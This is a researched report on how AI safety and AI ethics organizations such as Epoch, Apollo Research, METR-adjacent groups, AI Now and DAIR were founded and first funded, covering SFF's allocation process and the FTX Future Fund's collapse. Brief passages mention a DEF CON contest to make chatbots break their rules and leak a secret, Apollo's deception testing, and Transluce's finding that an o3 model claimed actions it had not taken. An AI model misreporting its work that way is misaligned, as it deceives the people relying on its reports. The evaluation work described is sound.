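Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a first grant of $1.96 million in June 2022, two months after the retreat. Epoch was advertising salaries of $60,000 to $80,000, far below what ARC had offered that year, so the grant could pay more than 20 senior researchers for a year before other costs. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows no other donor until Carl Shulman gave $100,000 in March 2023. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had given 99% of the listed total ($9.07 million of $9.17 million), an even larger share than at Redwood.

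Open Philanthropy was also a likely user of the research. Epoch wanted its forecasts to help grantmakers decide what to fund, and one of its first articles explained a forecasting model by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra. A funder that plans to rely on forecasts has good reason to want them to be accurate, but it may still influence which questions the researchers study.

Epoch left its sponsor gradually. By December 2024 it had its own Delaware corporation. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024) lists its four officers. Besiroglu, who later left to co-found the start-up Mechanize, was chief executive, and Sevilla was treasurer. Davidson, Epoch's first adviser from Open Philanthropy, was vice president. María de la Lama, who had worked on Rethink Priorities' sponsorship team in 2022, was secretary and chief financial officer.

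The new corporation did very little in its first year. Its 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, shows income of $180,010 and four unpaid officers, each working one to four hours a week. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch $4.1 million that April, so most of its money and staff must still have been at Rethink Priorities.

### Apollo's founders and starter funding

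Hobbhahn co-founded Epoch while still a doctoral student. In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,103 for nine months of AI safety research alongside his doctorate. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes of that grant. He also took part in SERI MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI and later joined Anthropic.

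Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) says that Hobbhahn then left Epoch to create Apollo. He would already have known how Rethink Priorities treated its projects, which may be why Apollo chose the same sponsor.

Apollo Research announced itself in London in May 2023 with a team of eight. Hobbhahn was chief executive, Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, Chris Akin was chief operating officer, and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Mikita Balesni and Lucius Bushnaq were research scientists, and Jérémy Scheurer was due to join them a few months later. The eighth member, Beren Millidge, soon left for another opportunity.

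Many of them had worked together before. Sharkey, Millidge and Braun came from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Akin had spent more than 15 years helping start-ups grow.

The team planned to test models for deception by studying their behavior and examining their inner workings. Balesni and Scheurer led the behavioral tests, while Bushnaq and Braun led the interpretability work. Apollo called this approach "narrow and deep" and contrasted it with that of ARC's evaluation team, which was testing a wider range of abilities. Apollo also thought the field would benefit from several "somewhat uncorrelated" teams of evaluators.

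Apollo said at its launch that it had enough money to get started but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It did not name its funders. Soon afterwards it applied to Manifund, a website where individuals recommend how to spend charitable money, for about $600,000 to hire three more people. Apollo first wrote in its application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that it could not publish a detailed list of its funders. After Austin Chen of Manifund asked for at least the total, Apollo checked with its biggest funders and disclosed about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from others.

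Open Philanthropy therefore supplied roughly 70% to 75% of the money, a smaller share than at Epoch. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists the exact sum as $1,535,480, awarded in June 2023, just after the launch. It is unclear whether Apollo had counted this grant when it calculated the shortfall. If it hadn't, the grant alone would have covered the shortfall. By the time of the Manifund discussion, Apollo could pay its existing team for about a year but not the new staff it wanted.

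Hubinger recommended $100,000 for Apollo through Manifund, alongside $200,000 from Tristan Hume. He disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn. Both donors worked at Anthropic, whose models an outside evaluator might want to test. Hubinger worried that Apollo might grow too fast and struggle to get access to the best models.

### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

Later in 2023, Hobbhahn argued publicly that AI safety needed more organizations, while admitting that he was biased because he had just started one. His main reason was that good people could not find jobs. He thought Apollo's hiring round at the time had attracted enough strong applicants to staff a handful of new organizations. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, depending on how much training they would need, but he had no solid way to estimate this. Existing organizations were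 growing too slowly to hire them all, and few people with families or established careers wanted to live on short grants.

Hobbhahn also compared the field with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo space program, which employed about 400,000. He put the number of people working full time on AI alignment at 100 to 500. He reasoned that if alignment is as hard as those projects, the field has to grow about a thousandfold. The comparison is loose, because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, and it isn't obvious that alignment research needs anything similar.

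He wanted funders to offer a starter package of perhaps $250,000 to $500,000, enough for five people to work together for six months. If the group failed, its members could take what they had learned to another organization.

Some people in the field thought the real shortage was good research plans or experienced mentors. Hobbhahn answered that new groups could begin by repeating and extending other people's work, and that researchers learn to mentor by doing it. Others feared that a new safety organization might speed up AI development. He replied that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a leading model. He had worried that administrative work would hold Apollo back, but no longer did, partly because sponsors such as Rethink Priorities could help with it.

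Funding was a harder problem. Cotra, by then responsible for Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, replied that the funder wanted to spend more in the area and might support new organizations. But she warned that someone who started one after reading Hobbhahn's argument might not easily get a grant. Her team was still hiring the staff it needed to make more grants.

Apollo's first year supports Hobbhahn's view of the available talent. The organization grew from 7 to 15 staff in about eight months, and new employees could typically contribute within a week or two. But Apollo Research (2024) reported that fundraising had taken much of its leaders' time, and that it had lost some candidates to industry because it couldn't make firm offers quickly or match their salary expectations. If money limits hiring, a new organization may compete for the same grants without creating many jobs.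 Counting rejected applicants can also exaggerate the surplus of talent, since one person may apply to several organizations.

Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organizations, drew 164 people to its *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI*.

### What sponsorship shows about an organization's origins

A sponsor provides administrative services and may not share the beliefs of the organizations it sponsors. Epoch's volunteers had published their best-known paper before the organization existed, and Apollo's founders raised their own money. Rethink Priorities was also a practical choice for Apollo because it could employ people in London and receive tax-deductible gifts from Americans.

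Unlike an accounting firm, which usually takes any lawful client who can pay, Rethink Priorities is selective. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects. These figures don't give an acceptance rate, because some teams may have withdrawn and Rethink Priorities may have started some of the 15 projects itself. But Rethink Priorities does require projects to fit its mission, and in 2022 it was looking for them within effective altruism. Its decision to sponsor Epoch and Apollo is therefore good evidence that it saw their work as valuable by the movement's standards, but much weaker evidence of what their founders believed.

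Epoch and Rethink Priorities, its sponsor, also collaborated on research, and a member of the sponsorship team became one of Epoch's officers. Apollo's launch announcement mentions Rethink Priorities only as its fiscal sponsor. Hobbhahn's stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy's startup grant link Apollo to effective altruism more directly than the sponsorship does.

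## How first grants were decided, and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A new organization has no results to examine, so a funder has to judge the founders, their plan and the opinions of people who know them. Open Philanthropy usually had one staff member make that judgment, SFF combined the views of a changing panel, and the FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 part-time grantmakers their own budgets.

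The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it went bankrupt. By then it had paid or promised millions of dollars to safety organizations, including Redwood, ARC and CAIS.

### One investigator at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. A grant investigator on its staff talks to the founders, studies their plan and budget, and writes up the case for funding them. If senior staff agree, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant to a donor, usually Good Ventures, which pays it. This is why Open Philanthropy says it "recommended" $1.25 million over two years for ARC in November 2022.

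An investigator can spend weeks on one team and can change what the team asks for, as happened with Rishub Jain's proposal. But founders whom no investigator knows may never reach that stage. Personal knowledge matters most at the start, when staff decide whom to talk to, and later, when they ask people they trust about the founders.

Open Philanthropy has not always published its reasoning for grants. It set out its doubts and a numerical forecast for the grant to Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, but its page on the ARC grant describes ARC's research without explaining how the investigator judged it.

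### How SFF combines its recommenders' views

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes applications from anyone eligible. Some applicants first get a Speculation Grant, a smaller sum paid before the main round ends. In 2024, these applicants were guaranteed a full evaluation. SFF later deducts the Speculation Grant from the final award. If the grant is larger than the award, the applicant keeps the full grant.

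Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, chooses a panel of "recommenders". They declare conflicts of interest, read the applications and interview some of the applicants. For each applicant, a recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how quickly the value falls in between. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers. Tallinn enters similar numbers for how much money to entrust to each recommender.

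A computer program then allocates the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step, it uses Tallinn's numbers to choose a recommender and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. That applicant's next dollar is then worth a little less, and the program repeats until the money runs out. Tallinn can adjust the results before paying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls this the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process".

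Suppose Tallinn has $100,000 to give and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Ana and Ben are considering two applicants, a new evaluation group and an established research lab. In the simplest case, the value of each additional dollar to an applicant falls in a straight line, from V for the first dollar to zero at M dollars. After an applicant has received m dollars, its next dollar is worth V × (1 − m/M).

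| Recommender | Applicant | Value of first dollar (V) | Point where more money is useless (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | New group | 10 | $50,000 |
| Ana | Established lab | 5 | $100,000 |
| Ben | New group | 0 | None of it is useful |
| Ben | Established lab | 8 | $100,000 |

Ana and Ben take turns, and Ben always chooses the lab. Ana starts with the new group. Once she has given it $34,000 and Ben has given the lab the same amount, another dollar is worth 3.2 to her at the group and 3.3 at the lab, so from then on she divides her money between them. The new group ends with $40,000, all from Ana, and the lab ends with $60,000, including $10,000 from Ana. Another dollar would then be worth 2 to her in either place, since 10 × (1 − 40/50) and 5 × (1 − 60/100) both equal 2.

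Ben thinks the new group is worthless but can't block its grant. SFF intends this, because it wants to fund projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". If the program had averaged the two recommenders' values before allocating anything, the group would have received only about $30,000. In 2024, SFF also added a simulated recommender that used everyone's average, but this accounted for only about 9% of the recommended money.

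The example also shows why applicants gain by asking for more. If Ana believed the new group could use up to $100,000, it would receive $50,000, even though she valued its first dollar no more than before.

In 2024, one SFF panel accounted for most of the money due to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's new forecasting group. SFF had a main panel of six recommenders and two specialized panels of three, one on fairness and one on freedom. The freedom panel recommended $352,000 for the project, the main panel recommended $71,000, and the fairness panel recommended nothing. The simulated average added $82,000, bringing the total to $505,000.

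A recommender who already knows an applicant has an advantage over one who has only the application form, and one well-informed supporter can be enough to secure a grant. An SFF panel in 2021 included Beth Barnes, who went on to found METR, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. The main panel in 2024 included Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and Scott Alexander, later a co-author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. Recommenders who declare a conflict of interest with an applicant can answer questions about it but can't fund it. SFF doesn't publish each recommender's choices, so outsiders can't tell whether Alexander supported the AI Futures Project.

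The same feature can help an unfamiliar applicant, who needs to persuade only one person. A founder with an odd idea and no reputation would probably do worse under a majority vote.

### The FTX Future Fund's staff and methods

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX after deciding at 20 to make as much money as possible and give it away. The Future Fund's launch announcement (2022) named him as the main donor, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, across causes that included AI safety, pandemics and economic growth.

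The FTX Future Fund was a new source of money for AI safety, but the people deciding how to spend it already had experience in the field. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had investigated Redwood's first grants for Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was on the team with Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and Avital Balwit joined later.

The Future Fund's staff wanted to find out whether they could give away large sums quickly without investigating every project themselves. They compared three methods in their June 2022 report. The totals below are rounded and include some investments in companies.

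| Method | Grants and investments | Total | AI portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million, one grant |
| Recommended by regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million, 60 grants |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $5 million, 15 grants |

The open call ran from February 28 to March 21. Applicants filled in a form, and founders of new organizations also sent a one-minute video. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and financed 4% of them. Reviewers scored the applications out of 10. A fifth scored 6 or higher, and the fund financed only 18% of those. Most applicants had a decision within about two weeks.

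Staff had hoped to attract founders from outside the field, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but few applied. Most of the applications that interested staff came from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's causes.

The result is weak evidence that capable outsiders didn't exist. One reader pointed out that three weeks was a short time for someone with a full-time job to come up with a project, and another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, didn't hear of the fund until mid-April. University administrators had to ask publicly for basic facts such as the foundation's tax status before they could process applications. People inside the movement were more likely to hear about the call in time and to have a project ready.

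"Regrantors" were part-time grantmakers with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. They found projects, dealt with the founders and recommended grants. Fund staff then checked each grant mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually approved it within 72 hours and arranged payment. The fund paid regrantors based on the number and quality of their grants, and partly on whether it later supported the same projects itself.

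In its 2022 call for regrantors, the fund encouraged them to use personal knowledge and asked whether there were "easy opportunities to support the work of people in the regrantor's network". But it said it was less likely to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist donors already supported, because it wanted to back new projects and bring in new people. One regrantor found a law student through the student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a job at a law firm.

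The fund kept the list of regrantors private. Readers who defended this said a public list would invite flattery and applications written to suit one person's tastes. One of them acknowledged that secrecy also had risks, including nepotism and too little accountability. The staff's screening for conflicts reduced the risk of nepotism, but a founder who didn't know any regrantors had no way to approach one. When the open call closed, such founders lost their main way to seek money from the fund.

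Staff thought regranting worked best. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and regrantors found many projects that staff would have missed. Staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, measured by value, even without deferring to the regrantors. These were early impressions, since most of the projects had only just begun and more than half of the regrantors hadn't yet recommended anything.

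### Promises and payments in 2022

The AI awards by June included $5 million to Ought for a research assistant based on language models, $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's alignment research at Cornell and up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to repeat its survey of AI researchers. They also included $50,000 in prizes for the NeurIPS trojan detection competition, which CAIS ran in its first year.

Redwood's $6.6 million is too large to fit within any of the fund's AI totals in June, so the fund probably made that award later. The fund had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune (2022), which also reported substantial donations to groups closely affiliated with the fund's board. One of the largest, about $14 million, went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had helped to start.

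In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10 in an open letter, which Fortune (2022) reported the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund probably couldn't honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

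Organizations still waiting for their grants lost the money, and those that had already received it might have to return it, even if they had spent it on salaries. After a bankruptcy, court-supervised managers try to recover assets for customers and other creditors. They can sometimes reclaim a gift from a charity that did nothing wrong, because the insolvent company got nothing of comparable value in return.

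| Recipient | FTX money | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About $6.6 million awarded | Never paid |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million paid, according to FTX | FTX sought a subpoena in 2023; repayment unconfirmed |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million paid | Returned, less expenses |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million paid | Settlement offer rejected; final repayment unconfirmed |
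| Ought | $5 million awarded | Payment and repayment unconfirmed |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 awarded | Payment and repayment unconfirmed |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could return its grant fairly easily because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were ready to fill the gap. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". It set the money aside until it was clear how to return it, and by 2024 had paid it to the bankruptcy estate after deducting legal and administrative costs. It didn't publish the exact sum. ARC recognized that the decision would be harder for groups that had spent their grants on projects they wouldn't otherwise have started.

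CAIS had much more money at stake. In October 2023, FTX's new managers asked a Delaware court for a subpoena for CAIS's donation records, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). They said FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. The request was part of an investigation and didn't establish that CAIS owed the money back.

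If CAIS counted all of the FTX money as 2022 income, FTX supplied about 98% of what CAIS raised that year and was almost certainly its first major funder. After its first-year spending, CAIS would have had about $5.8 million left. That was less than the sum FTX was investigating, so repaying it all could have used up CAIS's reserves.

Lightcone had spent almost all of its FTX money by the time of the collapse, mostly on shared offices, LessWrong and a related forum for alignment research. Lightcone said that it offered the estate a large part of its reserves and that the estate refused without making a counteroffer. The estate said that Lightcone and its sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, had failed to answer repeated attempts to contact them.

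The American arm of Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist projects, settled. Court papers supporting the settlement said that suing many of the smaller groups to which Effective Ventures had passed FTX money would cost more than it was worth. They also suggested that these groups might have extra legal defenses because they hadn't received the money directly. Small recipients therefore had less to fear than CAIS or Lightcone, but this didn't mean they had a legal right to keep the money.

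FTX also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic. The estate could sell them, so the investment didn't raise the same question of repayment.

### Warnings about the donor

The Future Fund screened its grants for conflicts of interest and possible harm, but recipients had no comparable procedure for checking the fund's donors. Habryka wrote in the discussion below the letter from Beckstead and colleagues that almost everyone he had consulted told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none of them had expected large-scale fraud. Almost everyone who told him of concerns seemed afraid of retaliation, and everyone who gave him details asked for confidentiality, which made the warnings hard to pass on.

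Lightcone took the money anyway. Habryka thought it was acceptable to take money from someone whose values he considered bad if it was given openly, because better donors would then have more to spend elsewhere. He also expected FTX's money to give Lightcone more freedom than Open Philanthropy's would. But he avoided a longer financial relationship with FTX and went to another funder for a property loan.

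A reader suggested that organizations publicly state their reservations when they accept a grant. This would have made the warnings easier to find, but a new organization with one major donor has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Who replaced the money

In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy granted $5.16 million to CAIS and $1.25 million to ARC, the same amount as the FTX grant that ARC planned to return. The timing suggests that Open Philanthropy was replacing FTX's money, but it may have been considering either grant before the collapse, and it had already supported ARC in March.

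FTX apparently supplied nearly all of CAIS's money in 2022, and Good Ventures supplied most of its identifiable grants in 2023. Both donors gave through effective altruist grantmakers.

The collapse also left Redwood more dependent on Open Philanthropy, whose share of Redwood's funding was 94% by early 2023. It would have been about 72% if FTX had paid its $6.6 million. Open Philanthropy's next grant raised the actual share to 95%. Redwood could absorb the loss partly because Open Philanthropy had given it a large grant three months before FTX failed.

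Money for earlier-stage people and projects was harder to replace. The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for regranting over about six months. In 2023, Manifund began regranting with about $2 million over a similar period. The Long-Term Future Fund, the other obvious source of small grants, already depended on large donors. Bergal had written in the fund's report on grants from late 2021 that smaller donors probably wouldn't give enough to sustain it.

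A small grant can affect when an organization starts. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety research group that got its first funding from Manifund's regrantors. Other funders later gave it more, but the early money let it begin work months sooner.

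## Organizations founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks

Other groups that test AI models or press for limits on AI companies had different founders and first funders. Their founders came from research on bias, the computer industry and student politics, and few started out worried about human extinction. Some feared that a biased algorithm would help decide who gets insurance or goes to jail, while others wanted a fair way to compare products.

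### AI Now and DAIR

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes also worked in industry before starting their nonprofits. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* names the American Civil Liberties Union as a partner and lists an advisory board that included a California Supreme Court justice, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. None of the listed board members came from the circle that supplied GovAI's first advisers.

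AI Now had funding before its official launch in November. In July, Data & Society (2017), a research institute in New York, announced that it and AI Now were among nine groups receiving grants from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* lists the fund's backers as the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, and Jim Pallotta. Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million, and the other seven groups shared $1.7 million, an average of about $243,000 each.

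Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* also lists $1.5 million from Luminate, a funder that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. It dates the grant to January 1, 2017, which looks like a placeholder for the year, so it is unclear which of the two grants came first. Either way, some of AI Now's earliest money came from Omidyar. The Ford Foundation added $250,000 that October for a staff member to guide research on civil rights.

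AI Now mostly does policy research, but some of its work concerns how developers evaluate AI. A three-year Sloan Foundation grant paid Crawford, Whittaker and a law professor to examine the datasets that developers use to train and test AI systems. A system that scores well may still work poorly for people unlike those in the test data.

AI Now no longer takes corporate donations. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among its past funders in the profile *AI Now Institute*, which cites AI Now's own website.

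Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. A year later she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as funders. SiliconANGLE (2021) adds the Rockefeller Foundation and reports a total of $3.7 million. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood more than twice that amount in 2021.

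DAIR began as a project of the charity Code for Science and Society, which sponsored it much as Rethink Priorities later sponsored Epoch and Apollo. One of DAIR's early projects used AI to analyze aerial photographs and found that housing for the wealthy had taken over most of the vacant land in a region where many poor people lived. DAIR does this kind of research rather than testing models before release.

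Gebru didn't regard foundation money as fully independent. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, a AI ethics group that will center marginalized* (2021) quotes an op-ed in which she argued that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy". If she antagonized a funder, her colleagues could lose their jobs too. DAIR therefore planned to earn some of its income from consulting.

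### Humane Intelligence

Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams ran the first "bias bounty" while working at Twitter. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their software. In a bias bounty, the organizers publish an algorithm or dataset, participants look for ways it treats people unfairly, and judges award prizes for the best findings.

In 2022 they and others started a nonprofit, Bias Buccaneers (now Humane Intelligence), to run such contests regularly. The founders paid for it themselves, with some seed money for the first contest, according to the nonprofit's description of itself in OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*. Orange's *The bounty hunters gunning for algorithmic bias* names Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Robust Intelligence as sponsors of that contest, which offered prizes of up to $6,000 and involved software that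 analyzes images of faces.

Its best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to TIME, about 4,000 people tried to make chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic break their own rules. They could score points for getting a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax or a racist rant. The winner got one to reveal a credit card number it had been told to keep secret. A public contest brings in many more testers than METR or Apollo employs, but each has little time and no special access to the model.

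### Industry consortia

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The companies provided its initial funding. The partnership brings companies together with academics, journalists and campaigners to write guidance, for example on releasing powerful models and labeling AI-generated media, but it doesn't evaluate models. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it saw no sign that membership had changed how the companies behaved.

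MLCommons tests AI models. Engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley began meeting in February 2018, and that May they launched MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers can train AI. The group became MLCommons in December 2020. eeNews Europe's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf* lists AMD, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the founding members. The first principle in MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles* is to "Grow AI markets and make the world a better place".

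In 2023 MLCommons started a working group on AI safety and listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first participants. The group's benchmark sends a chatbot prompts on a range of hazards and uses other AI models to help judge whether the answers are safe. A trial version in April 2024 covered 14 systems and seven hazards. For the full version, MLCommons decided to keep some prompts secret so that developers could not prepare their systems for all of them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase et al., 2025) presents the result as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of its kind.

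Google, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm provided the initial funding for that version. Unlike METR, which refuses money from AI companies, MLCommons let companies that sell AI pay for the test and help write it. Two of the three chairs named in MLCommons' *AI Safety Working Group* were professors, which gave some protection against a test designed to make its members look good, though the third chair worked at Google. But MLCommons prefers "grudging consensus" to narrow votes on big decisions, which gives a reluctant company more leverage than a single vote would.

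AI companies have funded outside safety research through another consortium, the Frontier Model Forum. In OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund.

### Encode

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in California in 2020, when she was 15. She wanted to defeat Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Voters rejected the measure. Encode began as a volunteer student campaign with no host institution or large founding grant.

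Encode's work later moved toward the risks that concern AI safety groups. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm from AI, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, who had been the Center for AI Safety's senior policy counsel, then joined Encode. Encode clearly grew out of a campaign about bail, but someone looking only at its recent staff and bills could easily mistake it for an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety.

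### The foundations behind them

A few foundations have supported several of these groups. Humanity AI, in the last row, is a joint initiative of ten foundations.

| Funder | AI Now | DAIR | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | $250,000 in 2017 and again in 2019 | Funder at launch | Holds a board seat |
| MacArthur | $2 million in 2026, after earlier support | Funder at launch | None found |
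| Omidyar Network | Backed the 2017 fund, later a direct donor | None found | None found |
| Open Society | Donor by 2024 | Funder at launch | None found |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | $500,000 in 2026 | $500,000 in 2026 | $500,000 in 2026 |

In 2025, the MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI, a five-year commitment, in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The initiative's founders include Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Kapor and Packard. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair it.

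These foundations form a network. They pool money, return to the same grantees and share a purpose, which DAIR's launch announcement calls "public interest technology". They also have some of the close ties that critics see in effective altruism. Lori McGlinchey directs Ford's technology program and sits on the board of the Partnership on AI. McGlinchey also spoke for the donors in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, which included a grant to the partnership. Holden Karnofsky had a similar double role at Redwood, but Ford is only one of Humanity AI's ten donors.

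Humanity AI is a looser network than the one around Coefficient Giving. Its foundations pooled only $18 million of the first money, and each otherwise chooses its own grants. Their interests range from journalism to workers' rights, so AI evaluation gets a small part of the total. The $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, which is less than the unconditional part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The two networks also overlap, since the Packard Foundation, one of Humanity AI's founders, supports METR.

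### Transluce and LawZero

Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who advised Redwood and Dan Hendrycks, launched the nonprofit Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT. Transluce builds open tools for examining AI models. Some of these tools describe what the units inside a model respond to, and one searches long records of an agent's actions for odd behavior. In 2025 Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 and found that the model often claimed to have done things it hadn't, such as running code on a laptop.

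Both of Transluce's founders had established academic careers, but Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2016, years before founding Transluce. The organization's early funders included Schmidt Sciences, which also supported Hendrycks, and Halcyon Futures, which later backed AVERI alongside Coefficient Giving. These shared funders are poor evidence that Steinhardt held Open Philanthropy's outlook, because he had complained in 2023 that it neglected academics.

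Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Mila, the AI institute he had founded, incubated it. LawZero aims to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio had been a leading AI researcher for decades before he turned to catastrophic risk, and he built his reputation independently of effective altruism. Still, part of LawZero's first $30 million or so came from established AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Schmidt Sciences also contributed.

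### Which of these groups work on AI safety?

Campos and Schiff treat AI ethics and AI safety as separate communities, though they admit this oversimplifies. Both communities care about deception, privacy and independent audits. They differ mainly over catastrophic risk, which some safety researchers consider far more important than the harms AI already causes.

Personal grievances hardened the disagreement. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned about AI, some ethics researchers asked why he hadn't reacted the same way when Google pushed Gebru out. Gebru had called for "Slow AI" in 2022, but she strongly criticized the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development because it emphasized extinction. Campos and Schiff find it odd that the safety community has allied itself more successfully with AI companies than with people who also want to restrain those companies.

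One argument for leaving the ethics groups out of a list of AI safety organizations is that people who ask who founded the field usually want to know who shapes decisions about catastrophic risk. DAIR's founder rejects that agenda, and counting the field's critics as members would make it look more varied without changing who runs METR or Redwood. A wide definition also has no obvious limit. If studying any harm from AI is enough, hundreds of privacy, labor and consumer groups qualify, and each network's share depends on how many of them the list includes.

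The argument for including them is that the "near-monoculture" critics describe is partly a result of the narrow definition. For years, effective altruists and rationalists were unusually likely to believe that AI could cause human extinction. If a group must focus on that danger to count, most of the founders will come from those two networks.

A group's name for its work doesn't settle whether it counts as an AI safety organization. When MLCommons formed its working group in 2023, its *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC* gave toxicity, misinformation and bias as examples of "safety risks". The group is now called "AI Risk & Reliability", and MLCommons' history page uses the new name even for 2023. A count based on names would have included the group and then dropped it, though it was still building the same benchmark.

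What an organization tests or studies is a better guide to how to classify it. A contest to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot is a test for dangerous behavior whoever runs it, so Humane Intelligence and MLCommons have a strong claim to be evaluation organizations. AI Now and DAIR have a weaker claim to be AI safety nonprofits, because most of their work concerns discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. But AI Now is becoming harder to classify. It has a chief AI scientist and a senior adviser on safety and security, and the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* (2026) included a $2 million grant to expand AI Now's work on national security.

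### Cooperation and conflict in 2025 and 2026

The two sides have worked together most easily on testing. Siméon Campos of SaferAI helped lead MLCommons' work with outside groups. In May 2025, MLCommons held a meeting on AI agents with Schmidt Sciences, the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and two testing bodies. It asked the 34 organizations there which tests they would want to see if they had to approve an agent product for 2026 that could place orders or issue refunds (MLCommons, 2025).

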